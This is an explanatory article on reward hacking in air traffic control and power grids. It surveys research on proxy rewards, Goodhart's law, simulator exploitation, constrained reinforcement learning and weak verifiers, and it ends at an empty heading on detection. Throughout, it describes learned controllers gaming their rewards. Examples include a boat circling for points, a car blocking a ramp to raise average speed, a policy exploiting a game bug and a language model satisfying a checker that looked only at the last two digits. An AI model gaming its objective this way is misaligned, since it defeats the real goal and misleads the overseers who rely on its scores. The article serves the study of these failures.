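# Reward hacking in critical infrastructure, with air traffic control as the main case

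## Reward hacking and how air traffic and power grids are controlled

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

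Researchers call this reward hacking, which happens when an optimiser scores highly on the measure its designers gave it but does badly at the purpose the measure stood for. An optimiser is any program that searches for the action, plan or rule with the highest score. The measure it optimises is the proxy reward, in this case the game's points. The true objective is what the designers and the public want, whether or not anyone has written it down as a formula. In the boat race, the true objective was to finish quickly and ahead of the others. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect that aim, and for human players they mostly did, because people expect to race when they play a racing game.

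The program learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at collecting as much reward as possible. This training produces a policy, the rule a controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. DeepMind (2020), another AI laboratory, classes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is partial credit given on the way to the goal to make a task easier to learn. Here the partial credit changed which policy was best. Circling the lagoon earned more points than finishing the race, so the program had not failed to learn, and a more capable learner would probably have found this policy sooner. One video game cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, since its designers placed the targets to entertain players, not to specify a task for a machine.

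Engineers often use proxies because, as OpenAI observed, it is hard to capture exactly what one wants a program to do, so they settle for something imperfect that they can measure. Air traffic control has the same difficulty. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that a mathematical cost function can easily express firm limits, such as the boundary of a block of airspace, but that controllers' preferences for standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres are extremely hard to encode. As a result, planning programs often produce routes that satisfy every constraint but look erratic to the people who must describe them over the radio. A related problem is that programs trained by reinforcement learning tend to issue a stream of tiny changes to heading and speed, which overloads pilots. Kent and colleagues do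 not call this reward hacking, and it may have several causes. But if the reward does not penalize radio calls, a policy can make far too many of them without lowering its score.

### Bugs, wrong predictions and attacks

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with other failures that need different remedies. An ordinary software bug is a gap between what programmers meant their code to do and what it does. In CoastRunners, the game counted the points correctly and the learning algorithm increased them. A tester who compared the program with its specification would have found nothing to fix, because the fault was in the specification. The loophole can also lie outside software. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes an electronic circuit, produced by an automated search, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, a shortcut its designers had not intended.

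Grid operators forecast demand, but the US Department of Energy notes that actual demand departs from the forecast, so operators must adjust generation to match. Better forecasting makes these errors smaller, but it does not cure reward hacking, which can happen even with perfect foresight. The boat's policy, for example, depended on timing each turn to when the targets came back. More accurate timing would have raised its score without bringing it any nearer to the finish.

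Unlike an attack, reward hacking needs no outsider with a purpose of their own. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes the usual defences of a control system: firewalls that keep intruders out, detectors that react if one gets in, and logs that record who had access. These defences would normally raise no alarm while a controller hacked its reward, because each command would come from a system authorised to issue it.

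### Three layers of air traffic safety

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Each layer handles the conflicts that the previous one left unresolved, and has less time to do so.

Much of the strategic layer is flow management, the planning of routes and departure times hours or more ahead so that demand stays within capacity. It can begin months before a flight. *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, gives the example of sending controllers from one facility to another to cover a seasonal peak. *ATFM Policy Review*, from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, says that planners organise their resources between a week and a day before the flights. For instance, they decide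 how to divide the airspace into sectors, the blocks that controllers handle separately. On the day itself they amend the plan as events require. ICAO acknowledges that nobody can forecast the weather accurately or model with certainty how one action will affect the overall flow of traffic. A bad plan tends to show up as an overloaded sector or a long delay, and planners often have hours to change it.

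Separation means keeping aircraft at least a required distance apart, and a loss of separation occurs when they get closer than that. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives the usual standard between airports as 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres). In its example, one aircraft flying at 400 knots is 100 nautical miles from the point where two routes cross and will reach it in 15 minutes. Another is 20 miles behind but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the leading aircraft reaches the crossing, the gap will be 5 miles and still closing, so the controller has to act before then.

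Software helps controllers find such pairs. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* distinguishes a planning aid that looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, a tactical aid that looks 5 to 8 minutes ahead, and an alarm that sounds when a breach is usually a minute or two away. If a mistake goes unnoticed until the alarm, the controller has time for perhaps one or two radio calls.

Collision avoidance systems are last-resort equipment on board aircraft that tells pilots to climb or descend when separation has failed. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024) reports that about 30,000 aircraft carry the present system, TCAS II. Its successor is ACAS X, whose logic engineers derived by optimisation. TCAS II issues its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and the pilot must react within 5 seconds. It works independently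 of air traffic control. Controllers learn of an instruction only when the pilot reports it, and must then stop issuing their own instructions.

ICAO does not let designers count onboard collision avoidance equipment when they calculate whether separation is safe enough. *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (ICAO, 2003) explains that any system of separation can fail, so the last layer must not depend on the parts that failed. The rule also matters for optimisers, because a planning program allowed to count the equipment could reduce separation to gain capacity without changing the calculated total risk.

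Separation distance is already a proxy for collision risk. ICAO defines the minimum distances as those that keep the risk at an acceptable level, and controllers use them because they cannot manage the risk directly. This works partly because people add margins that no rule requires. According to SKYbrary, controllers who calculate a conflict in their heads round towards the worst case, whereas the precision of the tactical aid allows smaller detours but leaves less room if an aircraft strays from its instructions. A program that maximised traffic subject only to the 5-mile rule would tend to space aircraft 5 miles apart wherever demand was high. It might record no loss of separation until a pilot misheard an instruction.

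### How operators run a power grid

A grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment, because storing electricity in bulk is still difficult and expensive. The frequency of the alternating current shows how well the two match. In North America it should be 60 cycles per second, and it rises when generators produce too much and falls when they produce too little. The spinning mass of the turbines first resists a sudden change, then devices called governors adjust each generator within a fraction of a second, and then a central system called automatic generation control changes the output of generators across an area. If the frequency still falls very low, relays cut off groups of customers to prevent a total collapse. Operators must also keep voltage within a set range and the current in each line below the level at which the line overheats. They cannot choose which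 line carries the power, because it spreads over every available path. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must also remain within its emergency limits after the sudden loss of any one element, even the most important generator or line. FERC says operators then have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could withstand the next loss.

Like the 5-mile rule, the N-1 criterion is a checkable proxy for something nobody can measure directly, in this case the chance of a widespread blackout. Many operators go beyond it where the stakes are high. For example, they prepare for the loss of two or three elements around a large city, or where one lightning strike could disable several lines on the same towers. A program set to minimise cost subject only to N-1 would not be rewarded for spending on that extra protection.

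### How infrastructure differs from a game

OpenAI could call the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing, but a comparable failure in air traffic could kill people. FERC points out that hospitals, emergency services and water treatment plants rely on uninterrupted power. A learning program therefore has to make its mistakes in a simulator. Kent and colleagues note that researchers often simplify the simulated airspace to get the training to work at all. These simplifications become part of the proxy, so a policy may score well because of something the simulator leaves out.

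Serious failures are also too rare to learn from in the way the boat's policy learned. FERC's account of major North American outages between 1965 and 2021 has only about a dozen entries. Before 2005 most cascading outages started when a tree touched a line, but more recently the typical trigger has been extreme cold or heat. This record is too thin to train a controller on or to show whether a proposed measure tracks safety. Engineers instead use more common events, such as losses of separation between aircraft, and accept that these are proxies too.

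Infrastructure is also tightly coupled. The sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can lower the grid's frequency from Miami to Toronto. On 14 August 2003 a power line in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off, three more did the same, and the load moved on to other lines that could not carry it. About 50 million people lost power. Air traffic is coupled more loosely, but Kent and colleagues warn that resolving one conflict between aircraft can create a worse one further along the route. A score that covers a single sector, or a single utility's territory, can improve while conditions in neighbouring ones get worse.

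Operators also can't switch the service off while engineers look for the fault, because aircraft in flight keep moving and power grids are slow to restart. The planning program that Kent and colleagues are developing tests each plan against 15 minutes of lost communication, during which every aircraft continues with its last instruction. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for up to two weeks after the 2003 grid failure. An operator who disconnects a misbehaving controller therefore needs a replacement that can take over at once.

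### How much authority an optimiser has

The risk from a badly chosen reward depends heavily on what the optimiser can do without a person's approval. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with European operators of grids, railways and airspace. Their 2025 paper, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describes three ways to use a tool that would divide airspace into sectors. It could only advise, leaving a supervisor to question and adjust its recommendations. It could carry out a plan once a person has approved it, which is known as management by consent. Or it could act alone, with people revising its decisions only afterwards.

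An advisory system can cause harm only through the people who follow its advice. The aviation magazine FLYING reports that SMART, a new planning tool for US air traffic, works in the flow management layer, and that human controllers will remain responsible for separation. How much this protects against bad advice depends on how long people have to think. TCAS II formally only advises pilots, but they have 5 seconds to respond and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to its advice, so in practice the advice determines the manoeuvre.

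Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and shifting generation takes eight, the operator has two minutes to examine a recommendation. Approval under those conditions may be little more than a formality. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent human oversight of such systems is feasible, even though regulations increasingly require it.

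Power grids already use automation that acts without human approval. Governors and protective relays respond before any person could, but each does a narrow job, such as holding a turbine's speed or disconnecting an overloaded line, by rules that engineers can inspect. A learned policy that could reroute power across a region, or aircraft across a sector, would have far more ways to raise its score. Kent and colleagues describe such policies as opaque and hard to verify. Railway operators are already exploring systems that detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out, while supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority. Aviation has been more cautious. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA memorandum by Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), found no basis in existing regulations for authorising aircraft operators to rely on automation as their means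 of separation.

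## Why optimising a stand-in measure goes wrong in theory

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), the paper that described the radio-listening circuit, defines precisely which proxies are safe to optimise. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy A to another policy B would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. In symbols, J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) but J_true(B) < J_true(A), where J is the total reward a policy collects on average. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

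"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot. A householder wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned, and values each at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the householder values the two rooms at 2. This proxy is hackable because it can rank a worse result above a better one. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, this cannot happen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless as long as their combined value is no greater than that of the least valuable room the reward counts.

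Even this limited safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, on a random half of days. Its average score on the stand-in measure is 0.5, whereas cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0. The householder would value these policies at 0.5 and 1 respectively.

A stochastic policy chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but holds however the environment works.

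The condition is so restrictive because expected reward is a weighted sum, over every situation and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Two measures with different weights therefore rise in slightly different directions across the space of policies. On a map where the true objective rises due north and the proxy rises one degree east of north, a step east and very slightly south raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. A stochastic policy can shift its probabilities by any small amount, so such a step is always available somewhere. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets still leave room to move in every direction.

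The result changes if the controller must choose from a finite list, such as twenty pre-approved reroutes. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true objective does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a technical condition that their proof needed. The policies on a list have gaps between them, so a small change in the reward weights can leave their order unchanged. But the proof starts from the true reward and adjusts its weights until two policies tie, so engineers cannot use this method if they cannot write down the true objective.

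The theorem also doesn't establish how often hacking happens or how bad it is. The reversal may be tiny, or may involve policies that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than some reference policy. For air traffic, the natural reference would be the way controllers work today, and a comparison with that is probably closer to what a regulator wants to know.

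### Wrong weights and wrong scope

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises three kinds of proxy error identified by Pan and colleagues. A misweighted proxy has the right factors in the wrong proportions. A proxy with the wrong concept replaces the intended factor with a different one, as in a simulated highway merge where average speed replaced travel time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the system.

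As an example of misweighting, suppose an air traffic program can take a short cut that saves one minute of delay, worth 1 point, but raises the chance of a loss of separation by 1 in 100,000. If the penalty for a loss of separation is P points, the average penalty per short cut is P/100,000 points, so the program gains by taking it whenever P is below 100,000. At a penalty of 50,000, each short cut earns a net half point on average. If the public would accept a million minutes of delay to avoid one loss of separation, each short cut does 10 points of expected harm for 1 point of benefit. A million short cuts would then add about 500,000 points to the program's score, but cause about ten losses of separation and lower the true score by about 9 million.

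Even a penalty of 50,000 minutes does not deter this action. Raising the penalty from 10,000 to 90,000 minutes would change nothing, but the behaviour would switch all at once at 100,000.

Suppose an airport can land only 90 of the 100 flights scheduled for a certain hour, and the measure of average delay has the wrong scope because it covers only flights that departed. Releasing all 100 flights and landing the last ten an hour late gives an average delay of 6 minutes. Never releasing those ten gives an average of zero, so the optimiser picks that plan. The measure gives each minute of delay the right weight but leaves out ten flights. The designers could count a fixed number of minutes of delay for every flight that never leaves, but this turns the scope problem into a weighting problem, because they have to choose the number. At 30 minutes, abandoning the ten flights gives an average of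 3 minutes, which is still better than 6. The optimiser will prefer to release all 100 flights only if the number exceeds 60.

Rare catastrophes make both errors hard to see in training. If a program tries the short cut 10,000 times in a simulator, there is about a 90% chance that no loss of separation occurs, in which case the short cut appears to have no downside. Engineers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Until one occurs, a higher penalty doesn't help a program that learns only from experience, because it has never incurred the penalty. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for safety-critical uses, notes that when events are rare, the estimated costs of some actions are based on little data.

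The scope error stays hidden because, on any day when the airport can land all 100 flights, a measure that ignores unreleased flights gives the same score as one that includes them. The scores differ only when something like a severe storm cuts capacity, so a training set with few such days contains little evidence of the error.

### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

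Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. If a score equals the true value plus random error, the best-scoring plan out of a thousand probably leads partly because of luck, and its true value will tend to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is fairly mild, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats it as the easiest form to correct for, since ordinary statistics can estimate how much to discount a high score.

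Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so it is a poor guide to damage in the strongest winds. A program that packed aircraft exactly 5 miles apart would also create conditions unlike those in which the 5-mile rule built up its safety record. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

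In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its correlation with the goal. A control centre that retunes its conflict alarm to sound less often will have fewer alarms but just as many conflicts. Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with their own aims. If a flow management program sets priority by the departure times airlines file, airlines have a reason to file times they do not expect to keep.

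How much harm results depends partly on how extreme the errors can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses this, again treating the score as the true value plus an error. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more, pushing the score up keeps pushing the true value up. If they are also independent and the true value has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of score brings about three quarters of a point of true value on average. Among the very top scores, the score and the true value become almost uncorrelated, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal still improves.

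The outcome can reverse if the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that score and true value can then be negatively correlated among the highest scores. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, so the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

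A common safeguard is to penalise a new policy for straying from a trusted one, but this can also fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the trusted policy. But when they measured the learned rewards used to train language models, the errors appeared light-tailed. A proxy that leaves out disasters could plausibly have heavy-tailed error, because the error would be near zero for most plans and enormous for a few. Whether this is true of any real traffic or grid controller is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring such tails in practice to future work.

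### Why more optimisation can help at first and then harm

A proxy may look trustworthy for much of a policy's training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why by representing the possible policies as points in a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the true objective's, training improves both at first. It then reaches a face, which is a limit on what any policy can do, and has to continue along it. The best direction along that face for the proxy may be a bad one for the true objective. Each further face forces another turn that could lower the true objective, so a decline becomes more likely as training goes on.

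At a busy airport, optimising for less delay might at first eliminate needless circling before landing, which saves time and gives aircraft fewer chances to conflict. Once no waste is left, delay may fall further only if aircraft fly closer together.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, collecting 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping training before any decline can begin. It prevented every drop in their experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. To apply the rule, engineers need an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and if they set that bound too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgement could help to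 estimate the angle. For air traffic, that would mean asking controllers to score policies on the qualities that are hardest to put into a formula.

### Policies that exploit errors in the simulator

A policy can fail even when the reward is exactly right, if the simulator it trains in is inaccurate. Suppose the simulated pilots begin each turn the instant they receive an instruction. A program trained there can leave every instruction to turn until the last few seconds. No penalty for losses of separation will correct this, because the late instructions cause none in the simulator. Researchers call this model exploitation.

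*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability by analogy with hackability. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The main theorem also resembles the one for hackability. Over any set of policies with room to vary in every direction, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does, or all the policies score the same, either in the simulator or in reality. A finite list of approved policies is less reassuring here than for reward hacking, because the paper gives a counterexample showing that for at least one such list, every imperfect simulator is exploitable.

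Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a program can plan before a reversal can exceed a chosen size. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, the number of steps that count should stay below √(ε/δ), where ε is the largest reversal the designers will tolerate and δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next. With δ at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1, the limit is 100 steps. To double that limit, engineers would have to cut δ to a quarter.

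The possibility of catastrophes makes these figures much worse, because the tolerance is measured as a fraction of the reward's full range. If a single step can cause up to 100,000 minutes of delay, a tolerance of one minute is 1/100,000 of the range. With the same simulator, the paper's exact formula then guarantees safety for only about 1.1 steps. This is a worst-case bound, and a particular policy may work well for many more steps. Still, a close match between a simulator and records of ordinary traffic is not enough to show that a policy trained in it is safe.

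### What a hard constraint does and does not exclude

Engineers can avoid weighing safety against delay by making safety a hard constraint, so that the program minimises delay only among plans that satisfy it. In the short-cut example, a rule against any action that raises the estimated risk stops the program from trading separation for minutes, so there is no weight to get wrong. The N-1 criterion for power grids works in much the same way, since operators may not ignore it to save money. But a constraint excludes only plans that exceed a limit on a quantity the program measures or predicts.

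In the standard formulation for reinforcement learning, that quantity is an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the constraint limits the expected total cost of a run, which doesn't guarantee that any single run stays within the limit, and that researchers can only estimate this expectation from a finite number of runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which meets a budget of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

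Tetteh and Fleming then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation among hazards. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the constraint does not explain all of the excess. On one task, though, an algorithm kept its average cost to 19 while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

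Stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst runs, did not solve the problem where hazards were dense. The policies almost stopped doing the task before their worst runs became safe. In simulated walking and running, by contrast, several methods brought the worst runs within budget without reducing performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and productive. If that carries over to air traffic, a constraint would reduce performance slightly in quiet airspace and severely in crowded airspace, where the pressure to optimise is greatest.

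Designers can also limit the risk of extreme outcomes instead of an average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes constraints on the probability of failure, using blackouts as an example, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme events to train on the worst outcomes. These targets suit infrastructure better, but they depend on evidence about very rare events.

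*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of what happens when the training data contains no accidents. A program has a cost limit of zero and two possible actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The program predicts costs with a model learned from the accident-free data, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. It therefore takes the unsafe action, which meets the limit according to the model. When real accidents start to register, training raises the penalty on cost. But the penalty is multiplied by a predicted cost of zero, so the unsafe action still scores higher.

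A constraint can also have the wrong scope. For example, a program can easily meet a rule that no flight may land more than 15 minutes late by never releasing the flights that would break it. Monitors and fallback controllers can stop a program from breaking a limit, but they can't detect that the limit is on the wrong quantity.

### Learning the objective from imperfect feedback

Instead of writing a formula, designers can have a program infer what people want from the choices they make. This might suit preferences that controllers find hard to express, such as natural-looking manoeuvres. But people who compare two unfinished runs tend to favour the one closer to success, so the program may learn to treat being close as rewarding in itself. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives an example in which a program waits in a state worth 0, passes through a stepping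 stone worth −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which the wait begins again. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, going round the loop earns about 1 per step. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone a value of just 5, staying there earns 5 per step in learned reward, and the program never moves on. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get. The notes also cite an experiment in which a program that learned a video game from human choices stalled at the top of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key.

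A different problem arises when an automatic checker used in training accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the training record looks the same whether or not any of them are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no monitor can tell the difference from that record alone, however complete it is. It also proves that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

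The errors can also reinforce themselves, because the larger their share of the accepted answers, the more they influence the next round of training. In one set of simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell throughout. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which classifies reward errors by their effect on training, points out that even a middling reward for a bad answer can stall progress near that answer.

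Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to set rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct, and used the results to steer the model away from errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

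In air traffic control, software that logs losses of separation is roughly equivalent to a checker, and an expert review of the flights it passed is roughly equivalent to an audit. But the reviewers have no known right answer to check against, as they would with a string of digits, so they have to judge how close an uneventful flight came to disaster. If the added risk is 1 in 100,000, reviewing a few hundred flights will reveal it only if the reviewers can recognise the danger without seeing an accident.

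## Experiments with simulated road traffic

Theory can establish that a proxy is hackable, but not whether a program will find the flaw during training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training programs on deliberately flawed rewards and measuring how well they did on the true objective. They used four simulated tasks: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari video game Riverraid. The traffic task is the closest to infrastructure, and other researchers have since tested remedies on the same simulated road.

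### Why stopping one car raises the average speed

The simulator, Flow, extends SUMO, a popular traffic simulator. Most of its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows when it gets too close to the one in front. A learned policy controls the rest. For each car it controls, the policy observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. It sets only the acceleration of its cars. On one road, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. On another, 10 to 20 human-like cars and one to four automated ones pass through a bottleneck where four lanes become two and then one.

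On the merging road, the true objective was mainly a short average commute. Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars, an example of a proxy that measures the wrong concept. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls average speed a reasonable choice, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

Policies with small neural networks learned to merge the automated car into the highway traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Stopping can earn more reward when the reward is based on the average speed of all the cars. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one automated car is waiting to join. If it merges, the highway cars average 24 metres per second and the merging car averages 15, so the average for all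 21 is about 23.6. If it stops, its speed is zero, but the highway cars average 25 metres per second and the overall average rises to about 23.8.

The average commute, however, gets longer. Each of the 20 highway cars saves one second, for a total of 20 seconds. The ramp car would have needed 40 seconds to merge, so after it has waited for a minute, its delay cancels that saving, and the delay keeps growing. Average speed and average commute time can both rise because a car's speed cannot fall below zero, whereas its commute time has no upper limit. Average speed also rises only if highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp. If two cars each lost 15 metres per second, a gain of 1 metre per second for each of the other 20 would not make up for it. As with the ten flights that never departed in the airport example, the average improves while a few users bear all the harm.

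It took a larger network to discover stopping, even though stopping sounds simpler than merging. Pan and colleagues think of capability as the range of policies that training can effectively search, and a larger network widens that range. Stopping also lowers the average speed at first, because the car's own speed is part of it, while the gain comes later and mostly from cars the policy does not observe. This may be why the smaller networks learned to merge instead.

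### Which of the planted errors did harm

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies. The table shows whether the true reward fell as they made the networks larger, and whether the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
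| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
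| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk instead of cost to the patient | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies did harm, four of them suddenly. All three types of error caused sudden failures in the traffic simulations, but the type alone did not determine the outcome, since one of the two misweighted traffic proxies was harmless. As an example of wrong scope, Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

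The game Riverraid shows that a proxy based on the wrong concept can still lead to good results. The true objective was the game score, but the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game's clock kept running. This let them survive without shooting or flying, an example of the simulator exploitation described earlier.

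Pan and colleagues chose the errors themselves and knew the true objective in each case, so the five in nine does not estimate how often real designers go wrong. The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers could change one thing, such as the size of the network, and keep the rest the same. Which objective counts as "true" can also be a matter of choice. In the insulin task, the proxy was a measure of medical risk and the true objective was a low expected cost for a patient with little money. The larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk but cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true objective.

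### What happens as programs become more capable

Pan and colleagues varied the networks' number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Where the proxy was harmful, larger networks tended to score higher on it and lower on the true objective. The sudden shifts in behavior are the most worrying result for anyone who has to approve a controller. An engineer who tested a series of small networks on the merging road would have seen cars merge every time, with no trend to suggest that a larger network would block the ramp.

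The networks in this experiment were very small. The policy that the researchers used as an example of acceptable behaviour on the merging road had a network with a single hidden layer of four units. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can change at a threshold in network size, but not where that threshold might lie for a real traffic controller.

Finer control had a similar effect. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller while keeping the network the same size. The proxy score stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell, so an operator who upgraded the controls and watched only the proxy would not have noticed the decline.

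"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports tests of training time only on the Atari game Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. As training continued, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, a pattern that Karwowski and colleagues later explained geometrically. The paper's table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward. A proxy may therefore pass one test of capability and fail another. In the epidemic task, more widespread testing gave the policy better information about infections, but its proxy score barely changed and its true reward fell slightly.

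### Why a good correlation is weak reassurance

Choosing a proxy that correlated with the true objective did not always prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy score was at its highest. In most cases where hacking occurred, the proxy and true rewards still had a clear positive correlation, though it was weaker after training. The proxies with very high correlations were not hacked. Average speed on the merging road was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

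Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless found a positive correlation between average speed and short commutes on the same road when an imitation of a human driver controlled the automated cars. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, but a policy trained to maximise average speed did so, and the correlation broke down. A traffic authority that checked average speed against years of ordinary traffic records would have found it a good measure and learned nothing about the blocked ramp.

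The less strict test of hackability that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, described earlier, therefore counts the correlation only in situations that arise under a base policy, their term for a trusted way of doing the task. The result of the test depends on choosing a good base policy.

### Detecting a policy that hacks its reward

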